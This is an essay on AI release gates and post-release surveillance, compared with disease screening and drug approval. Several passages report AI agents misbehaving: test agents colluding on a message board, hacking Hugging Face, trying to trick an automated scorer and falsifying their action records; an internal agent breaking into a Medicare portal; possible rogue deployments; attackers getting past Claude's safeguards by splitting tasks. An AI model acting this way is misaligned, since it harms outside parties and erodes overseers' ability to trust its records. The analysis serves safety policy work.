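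The law covers some of developers' internal use of their models. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than a public or commercial release. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The EU code calls for developers to describe how they use a model in their own development work. Charnock and colleagues object that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose.

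METR's assessment suits this risk better than a release test does, because METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of the companies' launch dates. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies could withdraw from the assessment without an announcement, and METR admits that its need for good relations with them affected some of its decisions, so its findings may be somewhat too favourable to them.

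### When the test did the damage

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking abilities with tens of thousands of agents. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) says it deliberately left out the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents were not supposed to have direct internet access or contact with one another.

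*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a later investigation at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that many agents had looked for ways to cheat, usually after OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task. Some discovered a way to communicate, and one set up a message board. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the others.

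OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the records of their actions, and some tried to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all minor, in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Travellers can hide a fever from a temperature check by taking paracetamol, but they can't alter the clinic's files. If agents could falsify records on a larger scale, evaluators would lose the evidence they need to work out what went wrong.

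Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack on its systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

The investigators had only six days on site and looked mainly at the period from July 7 to 13. They did not cover a later break-in by agents at OpenAI itself, which was outside their remit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. But they had more than a thousand complete transcripts, so the main facts are well supported.

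A release gate could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype and the damage happened during the kind of test that informs a gate. Swabbing a traveller doesn't start an outbreak, but testing a model can itself cause harm, as growing a virus in a laboratory to study it can. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has also described agents escaping from test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

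A developer therefore needs a check before it starts a dangerous test. This seems circular, because it needs tests to learn whether a model is dangerous. It can partly solve this problem by testing in stages, starting with a few closely watched copies. Running many copies makes tests more informative, but it also made the test that led to the Hugging Face attack more hazardous, because the attack grew out of cooperation among hundreds of agents.

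### If every model has faults

Most travellers are healthy, but every model has some faults. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, even the model that cheated least did so in 0.8% of runs. One could object that a method for finding rare infections is no guide to testing products that are all faulty.

The objection holds if each model corresponds to a traveller. If every model has a fault, the share infected, *p*, is 1. The earlier formula then gives a probability of 1 that a cleared traveller is infected, provided the test clears anyone. Every model that passes is therefore faulty, however good the test is, and a perfect gate would stop every release.

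A developer can avoid this problem by asking a narrower question, such as whether a model can substantially help a novice make a weapon. Some models can't, so a pass is informative again. But that pass isn't evidence about the model's other faults, so the comparison no longer supports concluding that the model as a whole is safe.

The objection fails if we treat each behaviour as a traveller. Most of a model's behaviours are harmless, just as most travellers are healthy. In the GPT-5.4 figures given earlier, the most common fault was fabricating facts, which appeared in fewer than 0.4% of replies. A gate can therefore remove some of the harmful behaviours without anyone having to claim that the model has no faults.

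Behaviours are harder to count than passengers, which weakens this version of the comparison. Testers can count replies, but whether two bad replies show one fault or two depends on how the testers classify them. Faults may also share a cause in training, so one repair may remove several or create new ones. Even with good testing, an estimate of the share of faults found is therefore less exact than a count of infected travellers.

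### Is a new drug a closer comparison?

A comparison with drug approval avoids some of these problems. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so every packet carries the risk of a missed side effect. Because nearly all drugs can harm someone, regulators ask whether the benefits justify the risks. They can approve a drug with a warning or only for certain patients, and they keep collecting evidence after it goes on sale.

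Many drug safety problems emerge after approval, despite years of trials. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, February 2026) followed 560 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2019. By the end of 2024, after a median of 12.1 years, the agency had taken safety action on 130, or 23.2%. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, the FDA added serious "boxed" warnings to 14.5% of the drugs and issued safety communications about 13.8%, while 1.4% were withdrawn for safety reasons. Some drugs are in more than one group.

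The 23.2% is not the share of side effects that trials missed, and it can't be applied to AI models. It also leaves out any harm that nobody has noticed. A later warning doesn't prove that a trial was careless, because a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 people. For drugs against rare diseases, the first safety action took about eight times as long to come, probably because so few patients take them.

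*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why the comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Drug regulators largely know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to estimate their probability. They can combine reports from thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule. Customers modify AI models and connect them to other software, so a report about one version may not apply to another. A thief could also use an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials poses little risk in storage.

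Airport screening better shows what a single check can miss, but approval followed by monitoring is closer to what an AI gate would need to be, because the pre-release test is only the first part of a longer investigation. Even drug regulators struggle to get the later evidence, however. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that only 26 of the 85 commitments to further research had been met five years later.

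US drug regulation also requires permission before testing. A company needs the FDA's clearance to study an experimental drug in people, so the FDA considers the danger of the trial before it begins. OpenAI needed no comparable permission to launch tens of thousands of agents with their usual safeguards removed.

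## How much risk does a release gate remove?

Nobody has published a figure for the share of total risk that a release gate removes, and most of the numbers needed to calculate one don't exist. A simple model can still show what that share depends on. In the two invented cases below, testing finds 86% of incidents, but the gate removes about 10% of the risk in the first and 38% in the second, because more of the harm in the second case comes from faults that the tests can find.

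### An illustrative model

Let the original risk be the expected harm if the developer released the model without testing it. Three quantities then determine how much risk remains:

- *s* is the share of expected harm that comes from faults the testing detects. It is a share of harm, not of incidents.
- *r* is the share of this detected harm that the developer's response prevents, for example by repairing the fault or blocking certain requests.
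- *b* is the rise in exposure that the pass causes. If customers drop some of their own checks because the model passed, and the remaining faults do 10% more harm as a result, *b* is 0.1.

The response prevents *s*·*r* of the original harm, and the extra exposure multiplies whatever is left:

residual risk = (1 − *s*·*r*)(1 + *b*) × original risk.

At the border, *s* is the share of future infections that would come from travellers the test can detect, *r* is how well isolation works, and *b* is the extra mixing by people who passed the test.

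### A coding agent and a chatbot

Suppose a company tests a coding agent that will keep gaining new tools after release and a chatbot whose setup will rarely change. The figures in the table are invented.

| Type of fault | Share of incidents | Share that testing detects | Share of harm, agent | Share of harm, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Rare | 4% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
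| Arising after release | 1% | 0% | 50% | 20% |

For both products, testing detects 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10, or about 86%, of incidents. For the agent, the share of harm detected, *s*, is only 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 13%. If the response prevents 80% of the detected harm and nobody becomes less careful, the gate removes 0.13 × 0.8, or about 10%, of the risk. For the chatbot, *s* is 48%, so the gate removes about 38% of the risk under the same assumptions.

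The agent's figures imply that an incident from a later-arising fault does 475 times as much harm as a common incident. That ratio is plausible, because a deleted customer database could easily do 475 times as much harm as a wrong answer that someone notices and corrects.

Detecting all of the agent's common faults instead of 90% would remove less than one further percentage point of its risk. Raising the detection of rare faults from 10% to 50% would remove almost 13 further points. But even if testing found every fault that existed before release, the gate could remove at most half of the agent's risk, because the other half arises after release.

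### When a pass does more harm than good

The gate breaks even when the extra exposure exactly cancels the harm it prevents. Setting (1 − *s*·*r*)(1 + *b*) equal to 1 gives

*b* = *s*·*r* ÷ (1 − *s*·*r*).

If *b* is any higher, the gate leaves more risk than releasing the model untested would have done.

| Case | Share of risk removed before any extra exposure | Break-even rise in exposure |
|---|---|---|
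| SARS, best case | 2.8% | 3% |
| Ebola, best case | 9.7% | 11% |
| Coding agent (invented) | 10.4% | 12% |
| Chatbot (invented) | 38.4% | 62% |
| COVID-19, best case | 40.2% | 67% |
| Influenza A, best case | 59.8% | 149% |

The disease rows use the detectable shares of transmission that Bubar and colleagues calculated for a near-perfect test, and assume that isolation then prevents every infection from a detected traveller (*r* = 1). Real tests and isolation do worse, so the true break-even points are lower.

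The studies of medical screening mostly found small changes in behaviour, so a rise of 62% is hard to believe, but a rise of 12% is easier to imagine. The benefit would disappear if one customer in eight stopped reviewing an agent's work after reading that it had passed, and the remaining faults then did twice as much harm at those companies.

The formula compares only risks and leaves out the benefits of releasing the model.

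### Which inputs anyone has measured

Developers have measured parts of *s*. OpenAI's forecasts of ChatGPT's misbehaviour, for example, show how well one kind of test predicts the frequency of a fault. But the forecasts cover only how often each kind of reply occurs, and nobody has estimated how much harm each kind causes.

Testing is also more likely to detect some faults than others, as in the hypothetical table. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance against harm that would require the model to act reliably and evade detection for a long time, but less against harm from one-off actions. This is an informed judgement about which faults testing would reveal, and it does not include detection rates.

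The share of harm from faults that arise later is a guess, and developers often leave such faults out of their risk assessments. One example is misalignment that spreads through a model's deployment after release. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, several developers' reports don't discuss it. Anthropic's report on Mythos does, but apparently without factoring it into the overall risk assessment.

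The effect of a safeguard, *r*, is easier to measure, because testers can try the model with and without it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, recommends that companies publish both results, and found gaps in what they reported about earlier models such as o1 and Claude 3.5. In SecureBio's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its classifiers, *r* was close to 1, but the benchmark doesn't include a determined attacker with months to work. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that many of the measures it lists need more research into their effectiveness.

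A safeguard also has to be running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably less likely than the general public to include someone who wants such a weapon, so the added risk may have been small. But testing the classifiers could not have revealed the problem, because they worked wherever they were switched on.

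The gate's effect also depends on whether the company acts on the findings. In the Belfer Center's review, companies had publicly documented a specific response to only 14% of the significant findings. If they ignored the rest, and each finding mattered equally, *r* could be no higher than 0.14, and the gate would remove less than 2% of the coding agent's risk. If they fixed every finding, including those with no public response, it would remove 13%.

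For *b* there is no measurement at all in AI.

### Attempts to put a number on the risk

The risk a release gate removes is hard to estimate, mainly because developers' safety frameworks measure what a model can do, while risk also depends on who would misuse it, how often, and with what result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The paper also notes that there is little data on harm AI has caused, so modellers have few outcomes against which to check their estimates. Even with better data, nobody could observe what would have happened if a developer had released the same model untested.

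The research organisation SaferAI applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They calculated the yearly damage in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these factors in one scenario, discussed their answers and estimated again. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. AI available at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

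The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models gave probabilities similar to the humans' but often much lower quantities. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because a product of four uncertain factors is very uncertain. The factors also affect each other, since a profitable type of attack attracts more attackers. The estimates could supply the "original risk" in the formula, but they don't measure how much of that risk testing removes.

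A survey of forecasts comes closer to that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Given the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

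Taken at face value, the survey's estimates imply that these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds. That is 89% of the added risk and 68% of the total 1.25%. But we can't attribute any of this reduction to pre-release evaluation alone. Screening DNA orders would work even if no developer tested anything, and the survey's summary doesn't separate the effect of screening from that of the safeguards on the models.

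Forecasts like these can also be badly wrong. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI and 12% of those with only the internet to complete the three main tasks. In fact, 5.2% and 6.6% did, or roughly four and five people. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do, but it is good evidence of how accurate the forecasters were.

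After learning the result, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the original survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Such wide disagreement about the size of the original risk makes it hard to believe that anyone knows how the harm divides between common, rare and later-arising faults, though it doesn't by itself affect the share of the risk that a gate removes.

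Anthropic uses a formula much like the one above but describes the terms in words instead of numbers. Its August 2026 Risk Report divides the risk from misalignment into parts and treats each as the product of the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. The overall rating rose from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure the terms. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk.

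Outside reviewers have checked some of these verbal ratings. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In a separate review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, METR (2026) agreed with the rating "very low but not negligible". That confidence rested partly on evidence that no pre-release test could have supplied, because METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

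### Deterrence

The formula treats the number of people who try to misuse a model as fixed. Safeguards may also make some of them give up, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to quantify. They calculate the yearly risk as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage if one succeeds, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) how common it is for people to spend that long. A red team, hired to break the safeguards, measures how much time they add. The developer then shifts *p*(*t*) to the right by that amount.

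Suppose a person needs four weeks with an unprotected model to have a 1% chance of success, and 20% of those who try would keep going that long. With safeguards, reaching the same chance takes eight weeks, and only 5% would keep going that long. The chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 0.2% to 0.05%, so the safeguards remove three-quarters of the risk even though everyone who persists gets past them. *r* can therefore be above zero even when a red team reports that it broke through.

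Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and the willingness to persist is probably the most uncertain of them. The argument is also hard to make when a few successful requests are enough to cause serious harm, because people have little time to get discouraged and give up.

Other people may never start because they expect to fail. If *d* is the share of harm that this deterrence prevents, the residual risk becomes (1 − *s*·*r*)(1 − *d*)(1 + *b*). With *d* at 10%, the gate would remove 19% of the coding agent's risk instead of 10%, and the break-even rise in exposure would double to 24%. Deterrence could thus matter as much as detection, at least for misuse, but it doesn't prevent accidents, because nobody intends them.

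### Faults that developers fix before the test

A developer that expects a test has a reason to look for faults early. Suppose the coding agent would cause 100 units of harm, and its developer repairs faults worth 8 of the 10 units from common faults before the official test. The test then detects faults worth 5.8 of the remaining 92 units, so *s* appears to be 6% instead of 13%. But the early repairs and the response to the test together prevent 12.6 units of harm, compared with 10.4 without the early repairs. Finding few problems at the gate is therefore poor evidence that the gate is useless.

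The same incentive can also do damage. Mowshowitz worries that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to optimize for the measurement. If it trains the model until the test no longer finds a fault, but the fault still appears in real use, then *s* falls and the risk stays the same. Outsiders would see a better score whether the company had fixed the fault or only trained the model to pass the test. Tests that the company has never seen would help them tell which had happened.

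### What a delay is worth

Some gates mainly postpone a release, and models of border screening show how much the benefit of a delay can vary. In Bubar and colleagues' simulations, the average delay to an influenza outbreak rose from 11 days to 96 when two infected people a month tried to travel instead of one a day. Even then, the delay was less than a week in 39% of simulations. Screening gains the most time when infected travellers are rare, and by the same reasoning a gate should gain the most time when few developers can build a dangerous model.

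The value of a delay depends on how people use the time. Imagine that a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and that defenders need six months with the model to repair them. If defenders get access immediately and the public gets it two months later, attackers have four months to exploit the flaws instead of six, which prevents a third of the harm if it accrues evenly. If defenders also have to wait for the public release, attackers still have six months and the delay only postpones the harm. If a competitor released an equally capable model after one month, the benefit of the two-month head start would be halved.

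The basic formula leaves all of this out. It would assign a value of zero to a gate that finds no faults, even if the weeks of testing had given hospitals time to update their software.

### Withholding the whole model

The formula also assumes that the developer responds to each fault separately. If the developer instead withholds the model from the public, it also prevents harm from faults it hasn't found. Finding one serious fault in the coding agent could therefore remove all of the risk from its public release, including the half that would have arisen later, but it would also remove all of the benefit.

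For such a gate, the relevant *s* is the share of expected harm that comes from models the test would stop. That share could be high if dangerous models tend to have at least one fault that is easy to find. Developers have too few models to release, and withhold them too rarely, for anyone to estimate the share yet.

### Harms too large to average

A certain loss of 1,000 lives and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a million have the same expected harm. Many people would not consider them equally bad, and a government might reasonably spend more to prevent the second, because a society can recover from some losses but not others.

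The percentages also depend heavily on the chance of rare, very large harms. Suppose the coding agent has one more fault, which testing can't detect, with a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000 times as much harm as everything else combined. The original risk doubles, and the share that the gate removes falls from 10% to 5%. If the chance is 1%, the share falls to about 1%. The tests are the same in both cases, and a developer couldn't determine by experiment which probability is right.

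Estimates are more informative when they separate the chance of a catastrophe from ordinary harm, as the biosecurity forecasts and the aviation rule do. But a very small chance is hard to demonstrate by testing alone. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials), a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate the aviation limit this way. Engineers instead work out how combinations of smaller failures could bring down an aircraft, and estimate how often each smaller failure occurs. AI developers can also list possible routes to a catastrophe, but they have no comparable failure rates to put into the calculation.

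## Is surveillance after release needed, and how well does it work?

Developers need surveillance after release because some faults don't exist yet during testing and others are too rare for testers to find. Surveillance here means continuing to collect and analyse evidence on how a released model behaves and how people use it, with the power to act on the findings. It works well against faults that are common, visible and repairable, but it is a weak defence where a single failure can do great harm, because it detects failures only after they happen.

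### Following travellers for 21 days

During the West African Ebola epidemic, health departments in several countries stayed in touch with travellers from the affected areas for 21 days, after which someone exposed to the virus is very unlikely to fall ill. Most of these travellers could go home. They checked their temperature every day, and anyone with a fever called the health department, which arranged isolation and a test.

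Craig Spencer, an American doctor who had treated Ebola patients in Guinea, passed the entry checks in New York on October 17, 2014, without a fever. He kept taking his temperature, reported a fever six days later and went into isolation. He had used the subway and gone bowling in the meantime, but he infected nobody.

Most monitoring found no cases. In New South Wales, according to Wickramage, public health staff assessed 122 travellers from affected countries between October 2014 and April 2015. Six developed symptoms that could have been Ebola, but none had it. If staff followed everyone for the full period, the monitoring covered about 2,560 person-days. Finding no cases this way is more informative than finding none at an airport checkpoint, because almost anyone infected with Ebola would have fallen ill while staff were still in contact.

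Officials could not follow every air passenger for three weeks, so they have to choose whom to monitor. Because both infected travellers who passed Freetown's exit checks were health workers, Wickramage considers it critical to monitor such workers closely in the countries they travel to.

### Swabs and aircraft wastewater

The swabs that the CDC used to study the predeparture testing rule came from its Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance programme, which began in September 2021. The CDC runs the programme to learn which variants are arriving, not to stop infected travellers. Laboratories pool the volunteers' samples by country of departure, test them within a day or two, and sequence the virus from positive samples within about ten days. By then the volunteers have left, and the CDC couldn't contact them anyway because the samples are anonymous.

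Testing aircraft wastewater provides the same kind of evidence without requiring anything from passengers. *Aircraft Wastewater Surveillance for Early Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Morfino, Bart and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial at New York's John F. Kennedy airport in August and September 2022. A sample taken directly from an aircraft can link a variant to the flight's country of origin.

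The CDC (2026) announced that by January 2026 the programme had recruited more than a million volunteers and analysed over 2,600 aircraft wastewater samples. The programme readily detected the virus. *The Impact of Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance on SARS-CoV-2 Variant Detection* covers 28,656 travellers who joined between November 2021 and April 2022. Of their 2,666 pooled samples, 504 (19%) tested positive, and the share reached 46% in one week of January 2022.

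The more important measure is how much warning the programme gives. For subclade K, a new branch of H3N2 influenza, it submitted the first two sequences to public databases seven days before anyone else submitted one. For the COVID-19 variant BA.3.2, the lead within the United States was much longer, according to Shakya, Ma and colleagues, in *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2*:

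| First US detection of BA.3.2 | Date | Days after the airport swab |
|---|---|---|
| Swab from a traveller arriving from the Netherlands | June 27, 2025 | 0 |
| Community wastewater, Rhode Island | November 11, 2025 | 137 |
| Report of a patient | January 5, 2026 | 192 |

Six months is an impressive lead, but part of it reflects weak surveillance elsewhere. US laboratories had been sequencing fewer patient samples since 2023, so earlier cases may have gone unnoticed. The variant also spread slowly, making up only 0.55% of US sequences between December 2025 and mid-March 2026, and a faster one would have given less warning. South African researchers had already identified BA.3.2 in a sample from November 2024, so the airport was not the first place to find it.

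Not every warning matters, either. *Wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 from aircraft to citywide monitoring* compared variants in aircraft, sewage and hospitals in Stockholm in early 2023. Wastewater revealed specific variants earlier than clinical testing, but the variants first found on aircraft from China did not spread widely during the study.

The programme's value therefore depends on what people do with the time. After the June swab, CDC laboratories grew the virus and made it available to other researchers, who needed it to test whether existing vaccines would still work. This did not keep BA.3.2 out. By February 2026 it had appeared in wastewater from 25 states, and genetic differences among US samples suggest it had entered the country several times.

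### How developers monitor a released model

AI developers can watch for general trends, as the airport programme does, and follow individual accounts, as health departments followed travellers from Ebola areas. Monitoring usually starts with automated review. Classifiers scan requests and answers for dangerous content, while larger models review agents' actions, and sometimes their written reasoning, and flag anything suspicious. A developer can review everything or only a sample.

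Investigators then decide what a flag means. A request to scan a network for weaknesses may come from a security engineer or a thief, so they check what else the account has done and whether other accounts behave the same way, which a pre-release test can't show.

If the investigators find misuse or a fault, the developer can warn the victims, the authorities and other developers. People outside the company can also find faults. Anyone with an account can test a released model, which is how Gray Swan compared the cheating rates of 20 models, and customers report what goes wrong in their work.

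Finally, someone has to act on what surveillance finds. The developer can ban an account, block a type of request, limit what an agent may do, restore an earlier version or withdraw the model. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that corrections after release have to be quick, which rules out retraining the whole model. To reduce the flattery in GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI first changed the system prompt. Withdrawing a model disrupts customers who have built products on it, so a developer may hesitate to do so without strong evidence.

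People may disagree about whether a system has a fault. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. The two sides applied different definitions of fairness to the same data, so more data would not have settled the dispute. An AI developer should therefore decide before release which findings would make it act.

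### An espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes the best-known success of this kind of monitoring. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious activity by a group that it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

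The attackers had got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent and by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

A pre-release test might have shown that the model could carry out each task, but only the accounts' activity showed that someone was combining the tasks into an attack. The attackers still broke into a small number of their targets before Anthropic stopped them. We also can't estimate from this case how sensitive the monitoring is, because nobody knows how many similar campaigns it missed.

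### The Medicare breach

A case from 2026 shows how much time can pass between an incident and a response. OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

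| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials find out | 92 |

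Nobody caught the breach when it happened. OpenAI found it later by looking back through billions of evaluation and training runs, so its records were good enough to reveal it. The company then took another four weeks to tell the agency, through an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient-level records or personal information. In September it apologised for the breach and its slow response.

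The agent was not a released model, so this was not strictly a failure of surveillance after release. But a developer needs the same logs, monitors and contacts to deal with released agents, which run on far more computers.

### How many failures happen before someone notices

Even good monitoring takes time to find a rare failure. A test of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If the released model has 100 million conversations a day, that failure happens ten times a day. If the developer reviews a random 1% of conversations and its monitor detects 80% of the failures in them, it will find 10 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.08 cases a day, or one every 12.5 days on average.

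In general, if there are *N* conversations a day, a share *p* of them fail, the developer reviews a share *c*, and the monitor has sensitivity *s*, then

average wait = 1 ÷ (*N*·*p*·*c*·*s*) days,

average number of failures by the first detection = 1 ÷ (*c*·*s*).

| Share reviewed | Average wait | Average number of failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 days | 125 |
| 10% | 30 hours | 12.5 |
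| 100% | 3 hours | 1.25 |

The average number of failures before one is detected doesn't depend on how popular the model is or how rare the failure is. With a 1% sample, a service with a tenth of the traffic would also have about 125 failures before detecting one, but over four months. The wait can also be well above average. For the larger service, a 1% sample leaves a 5% chance that the wait exceeds 37 days, by which time the failure will have happened more than 370 times.

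Failures also continue after detection. If the developer takes *T* days to investigate and repair the fault, another *N*·*p*·*T* failures occur. With *T* at five days, about as long as the whole GPT-4o episode, that adds 50 failures. Reviewing everything instead of 1% would then reduce the total from 175 to about 51. Nearly all of those 51 would happen after the first detection, so a faster response would then help more than a better monitor. If the failure instead continued for 83 days, as long as it took OpenAI to contact Services Australia, it would happen 830 times.

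False alarms slow the response further. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. If it reviewed every conversation, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day alongside eight real cases, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than 100 people working full-time. If it reviewed 1% of conversations, one or two people could check the alarms, but they would still see about 1,250 false alarms for every real case and might well dismiss the real one.

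Surveillance, like testing before release, works better when the developer knows where to look. If all the failures occur on a topic that comes up in one conversation in 10,000, only 10,000 of the 100 million conversations a day are on that topic. Reviewing all of them would find the failure in about three hours and take a hundredth as much work as reviewing a 1% random sample. Health departments used the same approach when they monitored travellers from Ebola areas and no one else. But a developer also needs some random review to find faults on topics it hadn't thought of.

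The calculation assumes that the monitor has an 80% chance of detecting each failure. If it instead always detects 80% of the *types* of failure and never detects the others, reviewing more conversations won't reveal the missed types. Someone outside the monitoring system, such as a customer or a victim, has to report them.

### Counting incidents

Incident reports are a good source of warnings but a poor way to compare products. If one coding agent causes 40 incidents in a million tasks and another causes 10 in 100,000, the second has fewer incidents but 2.5 times the incident rate.

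*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the regulation of driverless cars. American companies have to report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency. The reports may be incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and some companies know more than others about what happened to their cars. The crash counts also don't include miles driven. Researchers who had Waymo's mileage could compare crash rates over 7.14 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, but a company that supplies its own mileage has an interest in the result.

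AI developers likewise know how many conversations their models have, but outsiders mostly don't. Raw incident counts can also make a more diligent company look worse, because one that searches billions of old runs, as OpenAI did, will have more incidents to report than one that never looks. Regulators should therefore ask how much the models were used and what share of that use was reviewed, along with the number of incidents.

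### Current legal duties

European law already requires some surveillance of the most capable models. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

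According to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights, and can fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must have a plan for monitoring these systems after sale and must report serious incidents. But a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For now, the Act requires surveillance of the most powerful models but not of many sensitive products built on them.

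California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach, which injured nobody, probably would not have counted.

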